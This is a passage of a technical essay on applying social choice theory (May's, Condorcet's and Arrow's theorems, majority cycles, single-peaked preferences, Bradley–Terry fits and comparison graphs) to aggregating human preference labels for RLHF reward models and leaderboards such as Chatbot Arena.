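With three or five raters, the two cases are nearly impossible to tell apart. With 101, the majority is almost always right on the ordinary prompts and almost always wrong on the misleading ones, so adding raters can't raise its accuracy above 80%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a tension between Condorcet's two assumptions. We can make errors look independent by considering one kind of prompt at a time, but then most people will be wrong on some kinds.

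The jury theorem suits comparisons that have a correct label. If one response gets a sum wrong, for example, the theorem explains why several careful raters should find the correct label more often than one would. When raters disagree about whether advice on sleep should be short or detailed, there may be no correct label, and May's theorem is the better argument for counting their votes.

### When each pair has one label

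Collecting several labels for every pair is expensive, so a developer may prefer to spend the same money on more pairs with one label each. May's theorem still holds with one rater, but it becomes trivial because majority rule simply returns that rater's opinion. Anonymity has no effect, since there is nobody to swap opinions with. Neutrality requires a tie when the rater is indifferent, and positive responsiveness then makes the rater's preferred response win.

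If the relevant group has more than one person, May's theorem supports majority rule among the whole group. It supports using a single label only as a sample of how the group would have voted. A rule for combining everyone's opinions violates anonymity if it always follows one particular rater.

How often a sample of raters agrees with the group's majority depends on how divided the group is. If 60% of a large group prefers a, a rater drawn at random agrees with the majority 60% of the time, and a majority of three random raters agrees with it 64.8% of the time. If the group is split 52 to 48, these figures fall to 52% and 53%. This is Condorcet's calculation, with "correct" now meaning "what most of the group prefers".

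InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, which gives a rough idea of how often a single label differs from the majority preference. Suppose the contractors are the whole group and each label is an independent random draw from it. If they split by the same margin on every pair, 73% agreement implies a split of about 84 to 16, so a single label would match the majority 84% of the time. If they instead all agreed on 46% of pairs and split almost evenly on the rest, a single label would match the majority about 73% of the time. Any other pattern gives a figure between these two, so roughly one label in six to one in four would go against what most of the contractors preferred. This estimate doesn't account for any differences between the contractors and the model's users.

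In the earlier example of a question with a correct answer, where raters are independently right 60% of the time and either response was equally likely to be correct beforehand, adding two more labels to a pair raises the probability that the majority is correct only from 60% to 64.8%. If the three raters split 2 to 1, the majority's choice is correct with probability 60%, the same as after a single vote, because one vote on each side cancels out. If all three agree, the probability is 77%. The whole improvement comes from the unanimous cases, which make up 28% of the total.

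Drawing one rater at random for each pair is fair in a different way from majority rule, because everyone has the same chance of deciding and each new supporter raises a response's chance of winning. But May's theorem doesn't cover this procedure, because a decisive rule must return the same result whenever it receives the same opinions. Poplawski (2018), in *Self-consistency of voting implies majority vote*, notes that conditions of this kind exclude drawing lots. With a random draw, a response that 60% of the group prefers loses 40% of the time. Over many draws, though, the labels would show the 60–40 split, which a majority verdict leaves out and a Bradley–Terry fit can use.

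## Majority rule applied to many pairs at once

May's theorem supports majority rule for one pair of responses, and a developer who accepts it for one pair would presumably accept it for every other pair. Horan, Osborne and Sanver (2019), in *Positively responsive collective choice rules and majority rule*, point out that Arrow's conditions and May's don't overlap, so Arrow's theorem doesn't by itself show which rules meet May's conditions for three or more alternatives. Adding just one of Arrow's conditions, independence, to May's leaves only one rule, a majority vote on every pair, and the results of those votes may not form a ranking.

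### Combining May's conditions with independence

Suppose that, for every possible profile, a rule picks a winner or declares a tie between each pair of alternatives. These results do not yet have to form a ranking. Suppose also that the rule satisfies Arrow's independence condition and, on each pair, anonymity, neutrality and positive responsiveness.

1. Choose any pair, a and b. By independence, the verdict depends only on whether each rater prefers a, prefers b or is indifferent.
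2. Raters can hold any combination of these opinions, since each of them could rank all the other alternatives below a and b. The rule therefore gives a verdict for every possible list of opinions about a and b, which makes it decisive on this pair.
3. On this pair, the rule meets all four of May's conditions, so it is majority rule.
4. The same argument works for every other pair.

The output is therefore the pairwise majority relation, which puts one alternative above another exactly when more raters prefer it. With the three raters in the sleep example, this relation has a cycle, so no rule that always returns a ranking can meet all these conditions. Two raters with opposite rankings cancel out on every pair, so adding such raters two at a time to the original three gives a cycle for every larger odd number of raters. For even numbers, we can start from the two raters in Arrow's 1950 proof,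 whose votes put a above b but tie c with both.

This result is much easier to prove than Arrow's theorem because it assumes more. May's conditions leave only majority rule, and one profile is enough to eliminate it. Arrow's theorem also covers the rules that a developer might try next, such as giving some raters extra votes.

Gammie's *Theory May* gives a computer-checked proof of a closely related result by the economist Amartya Sen. Sen's version doesn't list independence separately, because it uses a stronger form of neutrality. Under this form, if the raters' opinions about x and y in one profile match their opinions about z and w in another, the two verdicts must match. Setting z = x and w = y gives independence, and setting z = y and w = x gives May's neutrality.

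The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to this stronger neutrality because it prevents a rule from using any information except preferences. A transfer of money from a rich person to a poor one can produce the same pattern of preferences as the reverse transfer, and the rule would have to judge both the same way. A developer using such a rule would have to give a 3-to-2 vote for the shorter advice about sleep the same weight as a 3-to-2 vote for instructions on making a nerve agent. Independence alone allows a different rule for each pair, but requiring May's conditions on every pair does not.

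### Linked questions

We can treat each comparison as a vote on a claim, such as "a is better than b". Each vote has only two sides, so May's theorem applies to it. But a group can accept several claims by majority that can't all be true.

This problem belongs to judgement aggregation, the study of how groups vote on logically connected claims. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved an influential impossibility theorem about it in 2002, and Franz Dietrich and List later derived a version of Arrow's theorem within the same framework. The problem can arise without any ranking at all. For example, suppose a developer's guidelines say that a response passes if and only if it is both accurate and polite, and three raters judge a single response:

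| | Accurate? | Polite? | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rater 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Rater 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority verdicts break the guidelines even though every rater follows them. The majority cycle has the same structure. Any answers to "is a better than b?" and "is b better than c?" are compatible, but answering yes to both implies that a is better than c. If the developer holds a separate vote on whether a is better than c, the result can contradict the other two.

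The number of pairs on the ballot matters less than whether they form a loop. A rater who compares one pair of responses for each of 500 prompts casts 500 votes, and the majority verdicts can't contradict one another, because a preference about one prompt doesn't logically imply anything about another. (A reward model that detects the same features in different prompts can still link preferences about them.) But three raters who cast one vote each can produce a contradiction if their three pairs form a loop. With three responses to one prompt, the majority verdicts on any two of the three possible pairs can't contradict each other.

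A developer who ignored the contradiction and ran a knockout tournament would get an arbitrary winner. In the sleep example, whichever response sits out the first round wins. If a meets b first, a wins and then loses to c. If b meets c first, b wins and then loses to a. If c meets a first, c wins and then loses to b. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Arrow later defended transitivity by arguing that a collective choice shouldn't depend on the path taken to reach it.

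### How many alternatives majority rule can handle

In 1979, the game theorist Kenjiro Nakamura worked out how many alternatives there must be before a voting rule can produce a cycle. A group of raters is winning if the output matches their preference on every pair they all agree about. The rule's Nakamura number is the smallest number of winning groups that have no member in common. Some profile produces a cycle if and only if the number of alternatives is at least the Nakamura number.

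With three raters, any two form a winning group under majority rule. Any two winning groups share a member, but no rater belongs to all three of {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}. The Nakamura number is therefore 3, so majority rule is guaranteed to avoid cycles only when there are no more than two alternatives.

In a cycle of three alternatives, one winning group prefers a to b, a second prefers b to c, and a third prefers c to a. Anyone in all three groups would have a cyclic preference, which no rater with a sensible ranking has. A cycle therefore requires winning groups with no member common to all of them.

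The Nakamura number of majority rule is 3 for any number of raters from three upwards, except for four raters, where it is 4. Four raters need three votes to win, so each winning group leaves out at most one rater, and it takes four such groups before no rater belongs to all of them. Four raters therefore can't produce a strict cycle among three responses, though they can among four. If the raters rank four responses a-b-c-d, b-c-d-a, c-d-a-b and d-a-b-c, then a beats b, b beats c, c beats d and d beats a, each by 3 to 1.

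Requiring a larger majority can prevent cycles, but the majority needed grows with the number of alternatives. To rule out cycles among k alternatives, the rule must require the winning response in each pair to have the support of more than (k − 1)/k of the raters. For three alternatives, this is more than two thirds, so the 2-to-1 votes in the sleep example fall just short and can form a cycle. For ten alternatives it is more than 90%, and for a hundred, more than 99%. Because a reward model can score any number of responses, no threshold short of unanimity would rule out cycles in every case.

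High thresholds also leave most contested pairs tied, and ties can break transitivity even without a cycle, as they did for the two raters in Arrow's 1950 proof. The absence of cycles guarantees only that at least one response is unbeaten.

### Extensions of May's theorem

Several researchers have extended May's theorem to three or more alternatives by changing the rule's input, its output or the conditions it must satisfy. Sen's version keeps full rankings as input but allows the output to contain cycles.

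In Goodin and List's version of the theorem, each person names one favourite, and the theorem singles out plurality rule, under which the alternative with the most votes wins. Gammie shows that this follows quickly from Sen's result. If we treat each ballot as a ranking with one favourite on top and everything else tied below it, a majority prefers a to b exactly when a has more first-place votes than b. Vote counts are numbers, so these majority preferences can't form a cycle. But the method avoids the cycle by discarding information. In the sleep example, each response is one rater's favourite, so the result is a three-way tie.

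Horan and colleagues kept the rankings as input but had the rule pick only a winner, or several tied winners. In their version of positive responsiveness, if one rater moves a winning response above another response, the first still wins, the second doesn't, and no new winner appears. Many rules meet this condition together with anonymity and neutrality, including the Borda count, which for three responses gives two points for each first place and one for each second place.

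To narrow the field, they added a condition from the mathematician John Nash's work on bargaining: removing alternatives that didn't win must not change who wins. The Borda count fails this test. Horan and colleagues cite an example with seven raters, due to Peter Fishburn:

| Number of raters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | y, x, z |
| 2 | x, z, y |
| 1 | x, y, z |
| 1 | z, y, x |

The Borda count gives x nine points, y eight and z four, so x wins. If we remove z, which came last, y beats x by 4 votes to 3.

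A strict Condorcet winner is an alternative that beats every other one by a majority. With Nash's condition added, choosing this winner is the only rule that meets all the conditions if we consider only profiles that have one and no rater is indifferent. If we consider even a slightly wider range of profiles, in most cases no rule meets all the conditions. With strict rankings, this impossibility holds for at least three raters and four alternatives, or four raters and three alternatives.

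This result is fairly encouraging for a developer who needs only the best response, because a Condorcet winner can exist even if there is a cycle among the other responses. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three responses beat one another in a cycle, with majorities between 51% and 54%, while a fourth beats all three. The developer could pick the fourth, but a reward model would still have to put the other three in some order.

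*An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* (2023) proposes different conditions, which single out a rule called Minimax. Minimax chooses the alternative whose worst defeat is the smallest, and with two alternatives it is the same as majority rule. Suppose that among 100 raters a beats b by 70 to 30, b beats c by 60 to 40, and c beats a by 55 to 45. The worst defeat for a is by 10 votes, for b by 40 and for c by 20, so a wins. This seems a sensible way to resolve a cycle, since it overrules the narrowest majority. But Minimax violates Nash's condition, because c would beat a if we removed b.

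*An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* acknowledges that other conditions lead to other rules and does not settle which set of conditions is better. May's theorem was persuasive because its conditions seemed hard to reject and only one rule satisfied them. With three or more alternatives, one must weaken some attractive condition, and different choices of which to weaken give different winners.

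### How often cycles occur in theory

When three raters each strictly rank three responses, we can count the profiles that contain a cycle. For a to beat b, b to beat c and c to beat a, each result needs at least two votes, or six in total. No rater can support more than two of the three results, so each must support exactly two, and no two raters can oppose the same one. The raters must therefore hold the three rankings from the sleep example, one each, which they can do in six ways. The reverse cycle adds another six, so 12 of the 216 possible profiles contain a cycle. If every profile were equally likely, the chance of a cycle would be 5.6%.

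With more raters, the chance rises to a limit of about 8.8%. Mossel derives this for an odd number of raters who choose independently among the six rankings, each equally likely. Write each majority verdict as 1 or −1, using the statements "a is better than b", "b is better than c" and "c is better than a". A cycle occurs when all three verdicts are the same, and the chance of that is

(1 + 3E) / 4,

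where E is the average product of two of the verdicts. If the verdicts were unrelated, E would be 0 and the chance of a cycle would be 25%. A single rater's answers have an E of −1/3, which gives a chance of 0, as it should for someone who never holds a cyclic preference. For the majority verdicts of a very large group, E approaches about −0.216, which gives the 8.8%.

Liu and colleagues obtained a figure of about 6% by a different method. They randomly drew the share of a population holding each of the six rankings, with every possible mix equally likely, and checked whether the population had a majority cycle.

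The 6% concerns cycles in the preferences of a whole population, whereas the cycles in Mossel's calculation all come from the chance selection of raters. The calculation assumes the population is split exactly evenly on every pair. Adding raters therefore doesn't remove the cycles, because the population has no majority preference for their votes to reflect. If the population preferred a to b, b to c and a to c, even by only 52 to 48, the chance of a cycle would fall towards zero as the number of raters grew.

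Adding responses makes cycles much more likely. Suppose three raters rank 30 responses at random, and we divide the responses into ten separate sets of three. Each set has a 1-in-18 chance of containing a cycle, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (17/18)^10, or about 44%. With 90 responses it is about 82%. The real chances are higher, because this calculation leaves out every set of three that mixes responses from different sets.

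Liu and colleagues prove that, with three or more raters, the chance of no cycle shrinks at least exponentially as the number of responses grows. The result holds for random rankings and for a model by the psychologist Duncan Luce, in which some responses are better than others. Each response has a positive weight, and a rater chooses first place with probability proportional to the weights, then second place from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. The weights must stay between two fixed limits, however many responses there are. The rate of decrease may depend on those limits and on the number of raters, so the theorem doesn't give a probability for a specific number of responses, such as ten.

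They also show that Condorcet winners become rare as the number of responses grows. For three raters, the chance that one exists is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of responses, so a hundred times as many responses would make it about ten times smaller. This holds even if one response has a larger weight than the others, as long as the weights stay within the limits.

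Liu and colleagues' theorem supports a narrower conclusion than the one they draw, that a reward model will, with high probability, fail to capture human preferences. In Luce's model, the chance that a random rater prefers one response to another is the first response's share of the pair's combined weight, which is the Bradley–Terry formula. The logarithms of the weights are therefore scores that fit the population's preferences exactly, and if the weights all differ, the population has no majority cycle. The cycles in the theorem arise because a fixed number of raters is too small a sample to order an ever-growing list of responses, many of which must be nearly equal in quality. For a fixed list with unequal weights, adding enough raters would remove the cycles.

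### Telling real cycles from sampling error

Sampling error matters even more when different raters label different pairs. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) note that each comparison usually gets a label from at most one person. They connect Bradley–Terry fits on such data to the Copeland rule, which scores each response by how many others it beats. A set of single labels can contain a cycle even if the population's preferences are consistent.

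Suppose 60% of a population prefers a to b, 60% prefers b to c, and 60% prefers a to c. If we ask a different random person about each pair, the chance of a cycle is 24% (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 for one direction plus 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 for the other), almost as high as the 25% we would get by tossing coins. By contrast, a population divided equally among the three rankings of the sleep example has a real majority cycle, with two thirds on the winning side of each pair. The table shows how often we would find a cycle in each population if a separate random panel voted on each pair.

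| Raters for each pair | Population with a consistent order | Population with a real cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 33% |
| 3 | 23% | 42% |
| 11 | 19% | 68% |
| 101 | 2% | Over 99% |

With one label per pair, the presence or absence of a cycle in the data is weak evidence of whether the population has one. With 101 labels per pair, the two populations are easy to tell apart. A developer who wants to know whether raters' preferences are cyclic should therefore collect many labels for each pair in a few loops of responses, rather than one label for each of many pairs.

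### Cycles in real data

Liu and colleagues cite work by Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard from 2001 as evidence that cyclic majorities occur in real data. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) provide a larger set of counts in *Beyond Arrow*, which treats the metrics in a benchmark as voters and the language models as alternatives. Their main data came from HELM MMLU, which records measures such as accuracy, running time and output length for models answering questions in 57 subjects.

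One cycle appeared in the subject of formal logic. GPT-4 ranked first on accuracy, followed by Qwen1.5 and then GPT-3.5. The order was Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 on running time, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Qwen1.5 on output length. GPT-4 therefore beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4, each by 2 votes to 1. This is the same pattern as in the sleep example, with three metrics in place of three raters.

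The majority relation was transitive in 93.65% of 198,702 profiles, each combining several models, several metrics and one subject, compared with 66.64% for random rankings of the same sizes. Some of the failures may be ties rather than cycles, because many of the sets had an even number of metrics. The rate also depended on what the metrics measured. It was 100% with three metrics of accuracy, but only 80.84% with accuracy, running time and length together.

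Cycles can be rare in single profiles and still appear in almost every subject, because a search over many combinations is likely to find even an uncommon pattern. Gordienko and colleagues searched all the sets of three models and three metrics that included both accuracy and efficiency, and found a cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects.

These counts are only indirect evidence about human raters, because running time and accuracy measure different things, while raters answer the same question and often want similar responses. Still, the comparison suggests that cycles depend less on the number of voters than on whether the voters care about different things. Raters who all judge accuracy may behave like the three accuracy metrics, while a group in which one cares mostly about accuracy, another about brevity and another about warmth may behave more like the mixed set.

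### Single-peaked preferences

Some patterns of preference rule out cycles. The best known is single-peakedness, which the economist Duncan Black described in 1948. Preferences are single-peaked if we can arrange the alternatives along one line so that each rater has a favourite point and likes alternatives less the further they are from it in either direction. Raters can have different favourites, but the same line must work for all of them.

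Suppose raters judge advice on sleep only by its length, and the three responses have 40, 150 and 600 words. Raters who like short answers will rank them 40, 150, 600, and raters who like long ones will rank them in reverse. Raters who like medium answers will rank the 150-word response first and the other two in either order. So no rater will rank the 150-word response last.

That is enough to prevent a cycle. Call the middle response m and the others s and l. In a cycle where s beats l, l beats m and m beats s, the majorities for s over l and l over m must share at least one rater, who ranks s over l over m. In the reverse cycle, the majorities for l over s and s over m must share a rater who ranks l over s over m. Both rankings put m last, which no rater does, so neither cycle can occur. In the original sleep example, each response comes last for one of the raters, so no arrangement along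 a line would make those preferences single-peaked.

The argument extends to any number of responses. Liu and colleagues prove that, when there are no ties, every majority cycle contains a cycle of three, so ruling out cycles of three rules out all cycles. For example, in a cycle of four, a beats b, b beats c, c beats d and d beats a. If c beats a, then a, b and c form a cycle, and if a beats c, then a, c and d do.

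Black showed that majority rule always gives a ranking when the number of raters is odd and their preferences are single-peaked, and that the winner is the median rater's favourite. If five raters' favourite responses have 40, 40, 150, 600 and 600 words, the 150-word response wins. With an even number of raters, ties can still break transitivity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Hervé Moulin's remedy, which makes the total odd by adding a "phantom" voter with a fixed ranking that is single-peaked on the same line. The other conditions still hold as long as the real raters' preferences are varied enough.

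Single-peakedness becomes very restrictive as the number of responses grows. A rater's least favorite response must be at one end of the line, the next worst must be at one end of what remains, and so on until one is left, so each step allows only two choices. For ten responses, only 2⁹ = 512 of the 3,628,800 possible rankings qualify. Raters who care about both length and warmth may easily have a ranking that doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions evidence that discussion sometimes gives people's preferences more of this structure. Raters who work alone don't get that benefit, though guidelines to judge only one quality might have a similar effect.

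Gordienko and colleagues describe another pattern that prevents majority cycles when the number of voters is odd. In this pattern, any set of alternatives splits into two groups, and every voter ranks one group entirely above the other. This could happen if some responses were clearly wrong, since raters with very different tastes would still rank all the correct ones first. Cycles are also impossible if no two voters disagree about more than one pair.

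None of these patterns is necessary for a consistent ranking. In the mixed set of accuracy, running time and length, preferences were single-peaked in only 39.79% of profiles, about half the share in which majority rule gave a consistent ranking. In another collection of 80 datasets, only four fitted any of the three patterns, but majority rule gave a consistent ranking in 40. In 21 of the other 40, one model beat every other model.

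## What the alternatives are when raters see two responses at a time

The argument from pairs is mistaken because the number of responses a rater sees at once can differ from the number of alternatives. The developer chooses how many responses appear together when designing the rating screen, but the number of alternatives depends on what the developer uses the votes for.

### Two-way votes that rank hundreds of models

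On Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models, a visitor types a prompt and gets answers from two models side by side. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes a ballot with four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. The site chooses the two models and reveals their names only after the vote.

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) say they chose two-way votes for *Chatbot Arena* because it is hard to get many different people to apply one grading scale. They fit a Bradley–Terry score to each model, and a model's rank is one plus the number of models with a higher score. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast some 240,000 votes on 50 models. Each vote compared two answers, but the leaderboard had to rank all 50 models, so there were 50 alternatives, which form 1,225 pairs.

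The list has since grown. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact*, a post marking two years of the leaderboard, counted more than 400 public models, which form about 80,000 possible pairs. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra joined the text leaderboard on 11 September 2026 and Claude Haiku 5.5 on 22 October. The site still fits a Bradley–Terry model, and in May 2026 it added a correction because votes from a new source favoured the answer on the left.

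A visitor who judges answers to their own prompt may have no overall ranking of models, but could in principle rank every model's answer to that prompt. We can therefore treat each visitor with a prompt as one voter, and the same person returning with another prompt as a second voter, since someone may prefer one model for code and another for poems. The leaderboard combines these voters' preferences into one ranking, although each voter compares only one pair.

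### Four possible sets of alternatives

It is less obvious what a reward model ranks, because nobody publishes a list of responses for it to rank. There are at least four possibilities.

In the narrowest case, the alternatives are just the two responses on the screen. This is the right description if a developer wants only a verdict on that pair, perhaps to decide which of two drafts to publish. May's theorem then covers the whole problem, but the developer wouldn't need a reward model, because the labels already give the verdict.

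A wider set of alternatives contains all the responses the developer sampled for one prompt. If the developer generates eight responses and keeps the one with the highest score, there are eight alternatives, even if raters compared only a few of the pairs.

Dai and Fleisig use a much larger set of alternatives, made up of prompt-response pairs, because RLHF aims to learn a reward function that can score any response to any prompt. This requires comparisons that raters don't normally make, such as whether a correct sum is better than a good sonnet. Dai and Fleisig assume that such comparisons are reasonable and well defined. A Bradley–Terry fit with a separate score for each response can't supply them, because adding 10 to the score of every response to one prompt leaves all the predicted votes unchanged. The standard training objective doesn't need them, since it depends only on the differences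 between scores for the same prompt.

One could ask raters to compare responses to different prompts. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, see no inherent advantage in comparing only responses to the same prompt, and they ran experiments with cross-prompt pairs. The order across prompts would then reflect judgments raters had actually made.

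The fourth set is everything the model could write in reply to a given prompt. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰ possible strings of 20 words. Most are gibberish, and raters will see almost none of the sensible ones. Still, this set seems to fit RLHF best, because the scores used in training have to rank new responses that no rater has judged.

Only the first of these sets is limited to two alternatives. The others can have three or more, and Arrow's theorem holds for any such number, as long as the number of raters is finite.

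### Whether structure among the responses helps

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* bases its caution about Arrow's theorem on two differences that Dai and Fleisig identified. Responses belong to a vast, structured space, unlike a list of candidates, and the language model changes as developers collect data. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) also notes that most research combining alignment and social choice ignores any structure among the alternatives.

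Structure in raters' preferences would help prevent majority cycles if it limited the rankings that raters could hold. In Dai and Fleisig's model, each response has a list of features, each rater has a weight for every feature, and the rater's score for a response is the weighted sum of its features. If length were the only feature, raters who cared about it would rank three responses either from shortest to longest or from longest to shortest, so no majority cycle could occur.

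A second feature removes this protection. Suppose a is short and neutral, b is long and neutral, and c is short and warm. If we count "long" and "warm" as 1 and "short" and "neutral" as 0, a rater's score is 0 for a, their weight on length for b, and their weight on warmth for c. Weights can be positive or negative, so these three scores can come in any order. The responses therefore form a free triple, and Arrow's theorem applies to them. The same is true of any three responses whose features don't lie on a straight line.

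*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes collecting new comparisons on the current best model and then fitting a new reward model. The changing model makes less difference, because each reward model still has to order more than two responses, even though raters see different responses each round.

### How earlier work applied the theorem

In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra takes the alternatives to be sequences of prompts and answers. Raters compare two sequences at a time, but he assumes each has a private reward function that ranks the whole set, with ties allowed. He states Arrow's theorem for three or more alternatives and introduces it with an example in which raters vote on three sequences. He doesn't explain what happens when a developer sees only a few labels from each rater.

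Asking raters only to compare pairs does not avoid Arrow's theorem if each rater has a ranking and labels pairs accordingly. Suppose the developer decides in advance who will label which pairs. The rankings then determine the labels, and the labels determine the scores, so the procedure turns a profile into a ranking. This makes it an aggregation rule in Arrow's sense. It ignores most of the profile, but Arrow's theorem also covers rules that ignore information. If the developer assigns pairs at random, the same argument applies to each possible assignment.

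In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) state the theorem for rankings and then ask what the alternatives should be. They consider a few explicit responses to a prompt, all possible responses, and every setting of a neural network's weights, and dismiss the last as unmanageable. They also point out that a rule can choose a different type of object from the one people vote on. For example, people could vote on single responses while the rule chooses a probability distribution over responses.

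Under that last option, even two responses can produce more than two alternatives, because the model could write a 60% of the time, or at any other rate from never to always. These mixtures lie on a line from "never a" to "always a". If every rater's preferences are single-peaked along this line, an odd number of raters can rank the mixtures by majority without a cycle. With three responses, the mixtures fill a triangle, and there may be no single line along which every rater's preferences are single-peaked.

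### The comparison graph and the cycle sum

In a comparison graph, each point is an alternative (here, a response), and an edge joins two responses if at least one rater has compared them. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an exact condition for when one score per response can reproduce the raters' choices on such a graph.

If a share q of raters prefers a to b, the log-odds of a over b are ln(q / (1 − q)). A 2-to-1 vote gives 0.69, an even split gives 0, and reversing the direction reverses the sign. In a Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of a over b equal r(a) − r(b). To get the cycle sum, we travel around a loop in the graph and add up the log-odds in the direction of travel. If the scores fit exactly, everything cancels:

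(r(a) − r(b)) + (r(b) − r(c)) + (r(c) − r(a)) = 0.

Xing proves that the converse also holds. If the graph is connected, each response in a compared pair wins at least one vote, and every cycle sum is zero, then some set of scores fits the data exactly. The scores are unique up to adding the same constant to all of them. To find them, we give one response a score of 0 and follow the edges outwards, calculating each new score from the log-odds. If two routes lead to the same response, they give the same score because the cycle sums are zero.

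In the sleep example, all three majorities are 2 to 1, so the cycle sum is 3 × 0.693 ≈ 2.08. If we follow the winners around any majority cycle, every term is positive, so the sum is positive too.

A cycle sum can also differ from zero without a majority cycle. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a to b, 60% prefer b to c, and 60% prefer a to c. Going from a to b to c and back to a, the log-odds sum to 0.41 + 0.41 − 0.41 = 0.41. Scores that matched the first two percentages would predict that 69% prefer a to c, when only 60% do. The order a, b, c still agrees with all three majorities, so only the percentages are wrong. A developer who cares only about the order could accept this, but not a majority cycle.

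### Exact fits without loops

Suppose each prompt has one pair of responses, and every response gets its own score, which we can choose freely. If a share p of raters prefers a to b, and a leads b by d = r(a) − r(b), the average loss is

−p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d).

The slope of the loss is σ(d) − p, so the loss is smallest when σ(d) = p. The fit therefore reproduces the exact split among the raters, including which response the majority prefers. No other pair uses these two scores, so the fit doesn't have to trade accuracy on this pair against accuracy on another.

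The same is true of any comparison graph without loops. We can build such a graph by starting from one response and adding the others one at a time, each with a single edge to a response already there. Each new response has its own score, which we can set to match the new pair without affecting the earlier pairs. If the graph has several separate pieces, we do this for each piece.

When raters are unanimous about a pair, as they always are when it has a single label, the loss keeps falling as the winner's lead grows, so no finite scores minimise it. In practice, a developer stops training at some point or penalises large scores, and the winner still gets the higher score.

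When each prompt has only one pair, the argument from pairs is right about the data, because the fit agrees with majority rule on every pair that raters judged. The argument does not extend to every graph without loops, because once two pairs share a response, the scores also rank responses that nobody has compared.

Suppose the three raters in the sleep example compare a with b and b with c, but never a with c. The fit matches both 2-to-1 votes exactly with scores of 1.39 for a, 0.69 for b and 0 for c. It then predicts that 80% of raters would prefer a to c, but two of the three prefer c. The labels look consistent because the developer never asked raters to compare a with c, which would have revealed the cycle.

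This fit also violates two of Arrow's conditions:

- Independence: If the raters' rankings change to b-a-c, c-a-b and b-c-a, each rater keeps the same order of a and c. But b now wins both comparisons by 2 to 1, so a drops from above c to level with it.
- Weak Pareto: If there are two raters, with rankings a-c-b and b-a-c, both prefer a to c. Each comparison with b is a 1-to-1 tie, so all three responses get the same score.

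Removing loops ensures that the scores agree with the labels. It doesn't ensure that the resulting ranking treats the raters' other preferences properly.

If no response appears in more than one pair, fitting a separate score to each response gives no information about how responses in different pairs compare, or about any new response. Sun and colleagues note that a typical dataset has only N/2 comparisons for N responses, too few to estimate separate scores reliably. Developers instead use a reward model that predicts scores from features of the text, which can link pairs that have no response in common.

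### Counting the loops in training data

The number of independent loops in a connected graph is

edges − points + 1.

Connecting n points in a graph without making a loop takes n − 1 edges, and each further edge closes one independent loop. When every pair of four responses is compared, the graph has seven loops, four of length three and three of length four. Only three are independent, so if the cycle sums are zero around the three triangles that share one response, they are zero around all seven.

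| Task for one prompt | Responses | Pairs | Independent loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare one pair | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Pick the best of four | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Compare every pair of three | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Rank four | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Rank nine | 9 | 36 | 28 |

Larger ballots don't always create loops. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* showed raters four samples at a time. If we split one rater's choice of the best sample into pairs, we learn only that it beat each of the other three, which gives a star-shaped graph with no loops.

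InstructGPT's contractors ranked between four and nine responses, so each ranking contributed between 3 and 28 independent loops. The reward model's training data covered about 33,000 prompts. If contractors ranked the responses to each prompt once, the data contains roughly 99,000 to 924,000 independent loops.

OpenAI found that shuffling these comparisons into one dataset made the reward model overfit, even in a single pass over the data, so it trained on all the comparisons from a prompt together and averaged their losses. Lambert points out that prompts with more responses would otherwise dominate the total loss. Averaging gives each comparison from a ranking of nine responses one sixth of the weight of a comparison from a ranking of four.

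Xiao and colleagues respond to the suggestion that RLHF avoids cycles because raters compare only two responses per prompt. They accept that some public datasets are collected this way, but say that the data behind advanced models such as GPT-4 is not. As evidence, they quote the InstructGPT passage about ranking four to nine responses.

This reply is right about the graph but weaker on cycles. The quoted passage describes InstructGPT, not GPT-4, and says that each contractor ranks the responses. Comparisons taken from one ranking can't contradict one another, however many loops they form in the graph. A contradiction requires labels from several people, or from one person who judges the pairs separately. Xiao and colleagues assume that labels come in this form because they know of no requirement for raters to give a strict ranking. InstructGPT's data is poor evidence for that assumption,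 though it may hold for other companies' data.

In the public datasets that Sun and colleagues have in mind, raters compare each response with only one other, so the graph consists of separate pairs. MultiPref has four raters for each pair, which makes a majority vote possible and the log-odds more accurate, but their votes still form a single edge.

The number of pairs each person judges affects where a contradiction can come from. We calculate from Chiang and colleagues' figures that Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses has about 2,400 conversations per contributor, while OpenAssistant, a volunteer project, has about five. Chatbot Arena had fewer than three by January 2024. The average Arena visitor therefore judges too few pairs to complete a loop alone, so most loops on the leaderboard must combine votes from different people.

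### The same votes with and without loops

The number of alternatives in Arena's votes depends on what we use them for, so we can't determine it from the dataset's format. One public release contains 57,477 votes on 64 models. If we use it to score individual answers, each vote compares two new answers, so a graph with answers as points and votes as links has 57,477 separate pairs and no loops. If each answer can have any score, we can choose scores that agree with every decisive vote. If we rank models instead, the graph has only 64 points, and many of the votes form loops.

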